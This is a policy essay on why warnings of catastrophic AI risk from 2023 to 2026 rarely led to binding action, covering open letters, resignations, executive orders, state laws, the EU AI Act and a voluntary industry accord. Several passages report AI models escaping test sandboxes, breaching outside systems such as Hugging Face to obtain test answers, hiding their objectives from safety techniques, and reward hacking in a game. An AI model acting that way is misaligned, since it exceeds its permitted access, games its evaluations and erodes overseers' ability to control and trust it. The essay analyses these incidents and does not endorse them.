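# Why warnings of AI catastrophe rarely lead governments or companies to act

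## What counts as a warning, and what counts as acting on it?

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* quoted him alongside similar statements from two colleagues, one of whom had just resigned. Two months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced stronger versions of the company's top models.

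People inside and outside the AI industry have made statements like Hubinger's since 2023. Over the same years, governments have passed few binding rules and companies have kept increasing their investment. How bad that record looks depends on what counts as a warning and what counts as a response.

A warning is a public or official statement that a technology could cause severe harm, made to change what someone does. This definition excludes some alarming documents. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that Anthropic told prospective investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". This is a remarkable admission, but companies selling stock disclose risks largely because investors can sue over the ones they hide. Anthropic did not write the passage to make anyone stop, so it does not count as a warning here.

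### What the warnings claim

Most of the warnings concern superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every intellectual task. No company has built it, but the argument starts from AI that already helps to build AI. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic published research in June 2026 arguing that its Claude models already wrote the large majority of the code merged into its own codebase. If such systems take over the design and training of their successors, each generation could produce the next one faster than people could, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) traces the idea to I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 of an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

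The argument also depends on alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, because speed alone would not make this deadly. Brookings gives an example of misalignment in which developers trained an agent to collect as many points as possible in a racing game, expecting it to learn to win the race. It learned to drive in circles collecting points and never finished. The mistake was harmless in a game, but a system with the wrong goal also has a reason to resist correction, because being switched off would stop it from reaching that goal. A system much cleverer than its overseers might be able to deceive them, copy itself elsewhere or block the shutdown.

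Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that Paul Christiano expects people to "permanently lose control" of any superintelligence they build without more robust alignment. Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined the company's board in September 2026, thinks that "most people could die" if that happens. Some evidence supports the early steps of this argument. Anthropic acknowledged in its share filing that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. The later steps are extrapolation, and the people making the argument mostly present them that way, as a chance of catastrophe within years from systems more capable than today's.

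Catastrophic AI risk is a wider term, covering any chance that AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. It includes the risk that someone uses a capable model to design a biological weapon, which could happen without superintelligence or misalignment.

### Who warns, and what they stand to lose

The first prominent public warnings came from outside scientists. In March 2023 an open letter asked AI labs to pause their largest experiments, and two months later hundreds of prominent people signed a single sentence ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A 2025 letter went further and called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. AI Safety Newsletter counted more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates and the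 two most cited scientists of all time.

Company leaders warn as well. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", given how uncertain alignment remains. In July 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier", together with more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies. Fortune (2026) noted that several researchers had resigned publicly over the past few years, most of them criticizing OpenAI.

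Insiders have seen models that outsiders have not, so their warnings carry weight that an open letter from a university lacks. They also have more at stake. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people in an organisation that is going wrong can leave, which he called exit, or stay and object, which he called voice. Hubinger used voice, while a researcher who resigns and publicly explains why uses both.

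Pay can affect the choice because frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, pay staff partly in equity (shares or rights to shares). This equity usually vests over several years, meaning employees earn it gradually, and anyone who leaves early gives up the unvested part. Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher whose resignation set off the September exchange, left two months before his equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

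A stock market listing raises the stakes further, because it lets the public buy a company's shares for the first time and gives early holders an open market to sell in. In Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, the company applied to list on the Nasdaq exchange and noted that its common stock had never had a public market. A listing can let an employee turn a fortune on paper into cash, at a price that depends on how investors see the company.

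### Four levels of response

The weakest response is attention, such as news coverage, hearings, speeches and posts that millions of people read. The September warnings got a lot of attention. Coxon's post drew over 110 million views, and Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence, arranged a briefing for senators. Sanders's proposal also counts as attention, because nobody has to obey a bill until a legislature passes it.

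The next kind of action is the voluntary pledge, a company's promise about its own behavior that no outside authority can enforce. The main example is the safety framework. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes it as a document in which a developer names in advance the capabilities that would pose intolerable risks without enough safeguards. One such capability is helping people with only basic technical training to make biological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI has promised to stop developing any system that reaches "critical", the top tier of risk in its policy, until stronger controls are in place.

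The company that makes such a voluntary pledge also judges whether its conditions have been met. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment, reached the open internet and breached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to the test they were taking. Several outside safety experts told Fortune that this may have crossed the "critical" threshold. OpenAI had not confirmed whether it did when Nolan reported on it later that month.

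A binding rule takes that judgement away from the company, because a government can punish anyone who breaks it. In mid-2026 Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with American export controls, which carry legal penalties. The episode is an awkward example, though, because Nolan described the administration as restricting models "with few rules or transparency". Binding action can also come after a warning without being caused by it. In the case of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, officials acted on what the system could do rather than on a call to prevent extinction.

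The strongest response to a warning is a change in spending or plans, such as cancelling a model, delaying a release, moving staff to safety work or building fewer data centres. Much of the money involved is capital expenditure, meaning spending on long-lived assets, which in this industry are mostly data centres, chips and the equipment to power them. *Anthropic inks $3.4 billion deal for gas-powered data centers* (Hong, 2026) reported one such purchase two months after the September warnings, but this change in spending was toward more capacity.

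Institutional action means a change in the rules that bind a government or company, or in what it plans, builds or pays for. Statements alone don't count, however senior the speaker.

A company can change its plans without any law, because no statute obliges a lab to train its next model and its executives can stop a training run whenever they choose. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research prototype involved and restricted access to it. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman later wrote that the company then paused training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost", according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

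Company law also allows directors to give up some profit for safety, at least at Anthropic. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' financial interests with the interests of the people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Directors could cite that duty to defend such a decision.

OpenAI didn't need a legislature's vote to make either decision, and it doesn't need one to reverse them. The four levels describe how far a reaction goes rather than how much it achieves. Shelving one prototype is a change of plans, but a modest binding rule that covers every lab might achieve more.

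### The steps from warning to action

For a warning to lead to institutional action, someone with the power to act must notice it, believe it, accept that responding is their job, choose a specific remedy and get it adopted over opponents' objections. A warning can fail at any of these steps. The steps do not always come in this order, and a company's leaders can go through all of them in one private meeting.

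Whether a warning is noticed depends as much on its timing as on its content. According to Fortune (2026), when Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, two senior researchers, left OpenAI in May 2024, much of the public saw the turmoil there as an internal corporate matter. By September 2026 most Americans had turned against the rapid building of data centres, many of them worried about their electricity bills, so Coxon's post reached people who already had a grievance against the industry.

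It is harder to get people to believe a warning, partly because of who gives it. Hubinger's post appeared weeks before a share sale that could value his employer at $2 trillion, and many readers took it for a blunder or marketing. Critics of Anthropic and OpenAI say talk of danger inflates the companies' valuations and encourages regulation that would favour the largest firms. Axios urged its readers to take the insiders seriously but also called their warnings "impossible to validate or appraise".

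Putting a number on the risk does not make a warning much clearer. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the founders of modern AI, has put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%. Axios observed that inside a lab, a figure like that can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. People outside hear it as literal odds, like a one in ten chance that a plane will crash, which no passenger would accept.

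Some reasons for disbelieving the warnings no longer hold. In July 2025 Brookings reported that policymakers were inclined to dismiss the concern as speculative, and argued that there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research at the level of an ordinary technician. Fourteen months later OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of an "automated research intern", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). A sceptic can still doubt that self-improvement would end in loss of control, but can no longer reasonably doubt that AI can do a share of the research.

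People can believe a warning and still think that acting on it is someone else's job. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described an industry coming to agree that it may soon need to slow down, but in which "no single lab can afford to pull the brake alone". In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by pressing on, whatever the others do, although all would prefer that everyone held back. The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" (reproduced in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*) said that every company and country is under competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and asked the US government to support an international effort. Anthropic's position was much the same three months later. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) read the company's share filing as showing that it would pace itself only as part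 of an industry-wide arrangement.

Warnings also differ in the remedy they propose. The September warnings proposed no rule for officials to draft, and Fortune (2026) followed its account of them by asking, "So what do we do about it?" The July statement was narrower. It called for the tools that would make slowing down possible, but did not ask any company to slow down.

Pachocki has since proposed a more exact threshold. Labs would track how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of its training, and would agree not to pass a set score until they had reached a milestone in monitoring AI behaviour. Kaplan welcomed the idea but found faults in it. Each lab measures the score on its own private code, so the results are not comparable. The score also doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good outputs,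 so a lab could respect the limit and still make its models more capable by other means. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same pretraining score, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of general capability.

A precise remedy also gives opponents something specific to oppose. The Trump administration has largely resisted binding AI rules, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent explained why in September: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." If China pulled ahead on AI, he said, "then nothing else matters". Bessent agrees with the people giving the warnings that very powerful AI may be close, but he takes that as the reason to keep going. He did not call the technology harmless or the researchers hysterical.

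## What followed the AI warnings of 2023 to mid-2026?

Between March 2023 and June 2026, warnings about catastrophic AI risk often drew attention, sometimes led to pledges, and probably helped bring about a few laws that require companies to disclose what they are doing. But no government stopped companies from training more capable models, and no frontier lab paused in response to an open letter.

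The table compares what people asked for in the best-known letters and resignations of those years with what they got.

| Warning | Request | What followed within about a year | Highest level of response | Did the warning cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | A six-month halt to training anything more powerful than GPT-4 | No halt; company pledges; a US order requiring reports on the largest models | Binding rule, on disclosure only | It probably helped, but ChatGPT had already alarmed governments |
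| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Treat extinction risk as a global priority | The same pledges and order; the Bletchley summit; a British safety institute | Binding rule, plus some public spending | It probably helped, but nobody can separate its effect from the pause letter's |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | A ban until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it | News coverage; a bill in Congress in September 2026 | Attention | Plausible for the bill, though other events came closer to it |
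| Resignations of February 2026 | Nothing specific from Mrinank Sharma, the best known | News coverage | Attention | Yes |

All four warnings drew attention, and two plausibly contributed to pledges and a binding rule, but none produced a halt or a ban. Half of them arguably worked if pledges count as success, but none did if only halts count. "Rarely" therefore understates how often warnings lead to disclosure rules and overstates how often they lead to limits on what a company may build. These four are also the warnings that people remember, and a count that included every worried essay and conference talk would show a much smaller share leading to action.

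### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), published eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, called for a pause that was public, verifiable and included all the key companies. If the companies did not agree to one quickly, the letter called for governments to impose a moratorium. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale technological risks, counts 31,810 signatures. Some early signatures were false because the letter leaked before its planned release and people maliciously added names to it, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023).

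No lab stopped working towards more powerful models. Max Tegmark, who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) six months later that he had not expected companies to stop, because their executives were locked in a "race to the bottom". A year after the letter, his colleague Aguirre (2024) wrote in *The Pause Letter* that the companies had, if anything, sped up.

If Tegmark, the letter's organiser, never expected the halt, its less famous requests may be a better test of its success. The signatories also asked for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on AI output, audits, liability for harm and public money for safety research. A year later, several of these existed in some form. The US government had ordered companies to report their largest computing clusters, companies had promised to develop watermarks, and Britain was paying for a safety institute,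 but Aguirre saw almost no progress on liability.

It is hard to know how much of this the letter caused. In the week after the letter came out, the institute said it had added to momentum, and pointed to UNESCO, which had called on governments to adopt its ethical framework for AI. But the institute has an interest in crediting the letter, and UNESCO's call was attention rather than action. ChatGPT had been released four months before the letter, and governments would surely have responded to it anyway. Aguirre listed the official measures that followed the letter but did not claim that it caused them.

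### The extinction statement, the pledges and the summit

Two months after the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group, published the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that almost anyone worried about AI could sign. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, his fellow AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The organisers wanted to make it easier to talk about the most severe risks and to show how many experts took them seriously, and by that standard the statement did very well.

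The extinction statement did not require anyone to take any particular measure. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, was a little more specific in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, calling for guardrails and institutions to be in place before they were needed. But a chief executive could sign the statement and then start a larger training run without breaking any promise.

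Seven weeks later, seven American companies promised to follow safeguards that the Biden administration had brokered, as the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree to follow a set of A.I* (2023). Eight more joined in September. According to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the second group promised to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, to protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and to report publicly on what their systems could and could not do. The listed commitments did not require a company to delay or cancel a model if the tests went badly.

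The extinction statement cannot have started this process, because the White House had already called in the heads of four leading AI companies in early May. The statement may have made the pledges easier to get, since several leaders of the companies that made them had just signed it.

Britain then hosted the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). They accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberately or by accident, partly because of problems of control. It was remarkable for so many governments to sign this within six months of the extinction statement, but their commitments were much weaker. They agreed to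 study the risks together, develop their own policies, and "as appropriate act".

The British government did spend money, though. It told Parliament in a written statement that it had launched an AI Safety Institute to test models, commissioned a scientific report led by Bengio, and encouraged the leading labs to publish their safety policies. The institute counts as institutional action, even though it didn't force any company to change its plans.

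By the next big summit, in Paris in February 2025, policymakers had turned their attention away from existential risk, according to Brookings. Brookings approved of the change because it considered other harms more urgent.

### The executive order of 2023

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 two days before the Bletchley summit opened. It was the first American measure to put a binding duty on companies that train the largest models. Under section 4.2, as printed in the Federal Register (2023), the Secretary of Commerce had to require these companies to tell the government three things:

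- what they were training or planning to train, and how they protected the process from attack
- who held the model weights, and how they secured them
- how the model performed in red-team tests, in which people try to make a system do harm.

Until officials set a better threshold, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Companies also had to report any very large computing cluster and its location, which came close to the tracking the pause letter's signatories had requested.

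The list of tests is the best evidence that the warnings influenced the order. Companies had to report results on whether a model made biological weapons easier to obtain, and on "the possibility for self-replication or propagation". Few officials had worried about software copying itself out of its developer's control before AI safety researchers raised it with them. But a company that found its model could copy itself only had to tell the government, and this section gave the government no new power to stop the release.

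President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The order had been in force for less than fifteen months. Biden could issue it quickly because it needed no vote in Congress, and Trump could cancel it quickly for the same reason.

### California and New York

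The clearest link between a warning and a statute is in California. In February 2024, nine months after the extinction statement, State Senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored it, and Hinton and Bengio publicly supported it.

The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 operations to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down completely, and hire outside auditors every year. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. The state's attorney general could have sued developers who broke the rules. The bill would have turned several of the pause letter's requests into law, including audits and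 a form of liability, though it would not have paused AI development.

The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024 after parts of the industry lobbied heavily against it. In his veto message, Newsom did not dismiss the danger, but he objected that the bill singled out models by their cost and size, when a smaller model might be just as dangerous and a large one might be used harmlessly. He argued that regulating only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. His objection has some merit, but it supports a broader law, and the one he later signed was narrower.

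Newsom first asked a group of academics for advice, and their June 2025 report focused mainly on transparency. Wiener wrote a new bill along those lines, SB 53, and Newsom signed it exactly one year after the veto. Large developers must now publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The causes it lists include a model evading its developer's control. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects whistleblowers.

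SB 53 dropped the audits, the shutdown requirement and the ban on unreasonably risky releases. The law is still useful because a company that violates its own published framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million, which makes part of a voluntary pledge enforceable. But the company writes the pledge itself, and $1 million is very little to a business that trains frontier models.

New York went through a similar process in a single year. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a clause that barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after the sponsors agreed to amendments that removed this clause and brought the text close to California's. Starting in January 2027, developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and fines can reach $3 million for repeat violations.

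In both states, legislators voted for limits on what companies could release, and governors reduced them to disclosure requirements. California also shows that a warning's first year is a poor measure of its effect. By May 2024 the extinction statement had produced no state law. SB 53 came 28 months after the statement, and few people would have predicted that law on the day of the veto.

### The European Union

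Aguirre counted the EU's AI Act among the developments that followed the pause letter, and called it perhaps the most significant. Although the Act was passed after the letter, the European Commission had proposed it in April 2021, almost two years before the letter, so the warnings did not prompt the proposal.

The letters are more likely to have influenced the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, than the rest of the Act. The Commission's original draft sorted AI by use, with strict duties for "high-risk" systems such as those that screen job applicants, and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added them during negotiations that ran through 2023, while the letters were in the news. ChatGPT's popularity would probably have led legislators to address these models even without the letters.

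Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to document them and publish a summary of their training data. Companies with the most powerful models must also evaluate them, reduce "systemic risks", secure them against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations belongs in this group. The duty to reduce risks goes further than anything in American law. All these duties were binding through mid-2026, but the Act gave the Commission no power to fine companies for breaching them until August 2026.

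The EU also postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. Most had been due in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed the duties to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported that month in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force". The delay is bad news for anyone worried about unfair hiring software, but it is weak evidence of how the EU responded to extinction warnings, because the rules for the most powerful models are in a different part of the Act.

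### The call for a ban and the resignations of early 2026

The Future of Life Institute's pause letter had asked for six months, but its *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in late 2025, called for an open-ended prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only on conditions that might never be met. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the statement, said it was not a ban in the usual sense but a demand for adequate safety measures on a technology that its developers think might cause human extinction.

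The coalition behind the call for a prohibition was much wider than in 2023. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists among the first signatories Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, who was Obama's national security adviser. The institute also released a poll in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, and only 5% supported the current lack of regulation. The institute has since counted 134,015 signatures, more than four times as many as the pause letter received.

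The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed the 2023 statement about extinction from AI, which committed them to nothing. They did not sign the later call for a ban on superintelligence. A ban would have ended a project that their companies were openly pursuing.

No government adopted the ban the statement called for. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act two months after the statement, but legislators had passed the bill four months before it. The closest thing to a result was the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. By then they had a more recent reason for a ban, because OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment.

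The resignations of February 2026 drew less of a response. Mrinank Sharma, who led the safeguards research team at Anthropic, posted a letter on 9 February saying that "the world is in peril". Business Today's *Anthropic's head of AI safety Mrinank Sharma resigns* (2026) called the letter cryptic and noted its many references to poets. Sharma worried about AI and biological weapons, and also about "a whole series of interconnected crises", as TheWrap quoted him. He planned to study poetry and "become invisible" for a while, and had posted nothing more by September.

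An OpenAI researcher resigned in the same week, according to the BBC report *AI safety leader says 'world is in peril'*. She objected to adverts in ChatGPT, a serious complaint about a business decision rather than a warning of catastrophe.

Sharma's post reached about a million people in two days. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) compared it with Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024, which drew 6.1 million views. Lichtenberg attributes the weak response to both posts mainly to timing, but in polls, the public turned against data centres in February and March 2026, almost exactly when Sharma left. The content of Sharma's letter seems to explain the response at least as well. The letter barely counts as a warning, since it accused nobody of a specific failure and asked for no specific remedy, so a sympathetic senator would have had nothing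 to propose.

### What did move the government in June 2026

The Trump administration took two steps on frontier AI that June, neither of which began with an open letter or a resignation. In April Anthropic had previewed Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit software vulnerabilities. Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* reported that concern about the cybersecurity risks of Anthropic's models prompted Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June.

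The order asks developers to give the government up to 30 days to examine their most capable models before wider release. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Companies can refuse, and under a clause quoted in Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the section cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing. On the scale of responses, the order is therefore an invitation to make a voluntary pledge. The Congressional Research Service saw the order as continuing a shift from the concerns of Biden's order, such as whether a system has human values, towards protection from cyberattacks.

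Ten days later, on Friday 12 June, the same administration took far stronger action by directing Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had released Fable that week. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company announced that it had to disable both models for all customers to comply. The Associated Press, in a report carried by Newsday (2026), described the controls as the government's most significant step so far to restrict the most advanced models.

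The Commerce Department's controls came closest to a halt in this period, but they stopped people from using two finished models and left Anthropic free to train the next ones. They were also brief. Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, reported on 1 July that the department had lifted them without ever explaining them.

The trigger was narrow. PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* reported that on that Friday Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, had told White House officials that researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration of what it believed was the same technique and said it exposed only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. If Anthropic was right, the danger was trivial next to the one Hinton and Bengio had been describing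 for three years. But Jassy had brought officials a specific flaw in one product, and they had a legal power they could use before the weekend.

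## What changed after the insiders' warnings of July to September 2026?

Three weeks after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone, leaders of six American technology companies signed a safety accord with President Trump. Nothing that followed the 2023 letters came as quickly. But the accord is voluntary and carries no penalties, and officials had other reasons to act before Coxon's warning.

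### Models that broke out of their tests

In July, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Meta disclosed a similar case in early August. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Anthropic had reported four cases by the end of September in which its Claude models reached the internet from an evaluation and entered other organisations' systems without permission.

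Some cases came to light late. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) described one from May, in which OpenAI agents hacked a German website and used it to post messages to each other. OpenAI officials had known about it for weeks when Reuters broke the story on 4 September, which gave outsiders reason to wonder whether the labs had left other incidents undisclosed.

All of this was far from extinction. At Hugging Face, the models were only trying to get the answers to a test. But until that summer, an official could fairly call the idea that developers could lose control of a model speculative. After July, there was a real case that the official could ask Hugging Face about.

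### The July letter

On 28 July, employees of the leading labs published "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Their reason was that society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with new risks and strengthen security and oversight (quoted in Reece, 2026).

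Fortune (2026) called the language careful and slightly vague. Still, asking for the tools first makes some sense, because a joint promise to slow down means little unless each party can check that the others are keeping it.

A copy of the letter's list of signatories saved on the first day, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. By early August, Willison put the total at 1,324.

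Many of the people who signed the letter were not at odds with their employers. Besides Dario Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, the signatories included OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, and its head of safety, Saachi Jain, according to Mowshowitz. Anthropic endorsed the letter as a company. Axios reported that Sam Altman told reporters OpenAI had helped shape the wording, and that he had already talked to White House officials about the need to slow AI development.

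Two of the employers agreed with the letter, so it is hard to dismiss as the complaint of a few unhappy employees. For the same reason, it is a poor test of what employees can achieve against their employers' wishes.

The break-in at Hugging Face was already public when the July letter appeared, and Euronews' *The people building AI are asking governments to 'decelerate' the industry* (2026) presented the letter as a reaction to the break-in. The letter was therefore partly an effect of the incidents, which makes it harder to weigh the two as separate causes of what came later.

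### Coxon's resignation

OpenAI's leaders spoke up next. In a blog post called "An Alien Mind", Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Dean Ball, the company's head of strategic futures, described a future of "self-sovereign" agents that could earn money and buy their own computing power, out of human reach. Axios reported both on 9 September and noted that Altman and other OpenAI leaders had given warnings days before the Anthropic researchers.

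Coxon resigned on 8 September after three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026), Coxon wrote that OpenAI's staff had not taken in how much was at stake, while Anthropic's understood the danger well but were trying to reach superintelligence first because they believed no rival would be as careful.

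He also anticipated the objection that talk of extinction is advertising. He wrote that executives and senior researchers tone down their language for the press: "I hear the same people express fear privately". Only an insider could report this, and nobody outside the companies can check it.

Coxon's warning cost him money because he gave up unvested equity by leaving. His post drew roughly a hundred times as many views as Mrinank Sharma's February letter did in its first two days.

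Two colleagues who still worked at Anthropic then publicly backed him, which Nolan identified as the difference from earlier resignations. Besides giving his odds of more than 10%, Evan Hubinger wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was not clearly on track to have one.

Samuel Marks, who leads an AI oversight team at Anthropic, stressed that he was speaking for himself. He wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, perhaps within the next few years, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said they keep building it because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. He added that their methods can "nudge" a model towards better behaviour but cannot reliably align it, and cited the summer's break-ins as evidence.

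The probabilities were less new than the coverage suggested. Nolan compared Hubinger's figure with a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts. The typical machine learning researcher in that survey gave a 5% chance of AI causing extinction or something similarly bad, and 10% when asked specifically about losing control of advanced systems. Hubinger's estimate is more alarming than the comparison suggests, because it covers only ten years and the survey set no deadline.

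Hubinger's remark about the missing plan was probably more useful to officials than his estimate of the odds of extinction, since a regulator can't do much with one person's estimate. As head of alignment science at a frontier lab, he had said that his company did not know how to control what it was trying to build, and a regulator could ask the company to show otherwise.

### The order and the accord of 29 September

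The administration resisted at first. Trump had pushed back on calls for new AI safety rules, and that month his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, ruled out a pause. On 29 September, Trump met industry leaders at the White House and signed two documents that are easy to confuse.

The executive order changes the government's vocabulary but requires nothing of AI companies. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), it replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence". Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, reported that federal agencies are to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in official communications. This makes official documents harder to read, because "Super Intelligence" now covers customer service chatbots as well as the superintelligence that researchers fear.

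The accord is the document with safety commitments in it. It runs to two pages. The company signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose company xAI belongs to SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon are not among them. Mascellino lists four layers of control that a company training frontier models should have:

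1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also make sure that their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff have fixed the problems found.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing.
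4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and sees that the company fixes the problems.

The arrangement is familiar from banking. It goes further than the 2023 pledges, which promised some outside testing of models but no auditor reporting to the board. But its four layers include no duty to publish the auditor's findings or to hold back a model that fails, and no limit on how fast capabilities may grow.

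The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The accord states that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. For now it creates no regulatory requirements. Trump told reporters that it was "morally binding" and that AI firms should police themselves. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

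The signatories did not all agree on how large the risks were. Zuckerberg called the accord "a start" that the whole industry could accept, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). Most voluntary agreements fit that description. Every company has to be willing to sign, so the least worried one has a good deal of say over the terms.

### The Super Intelligence Force

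Trump announced an AI task force on 4 October, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. Its charter, adopted on 15 October, gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI.

At that first official meeting, the task force commissioned a report from the President's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). The last subject was the closest the administration had come to putting the researchers' main fear on an official agenda.

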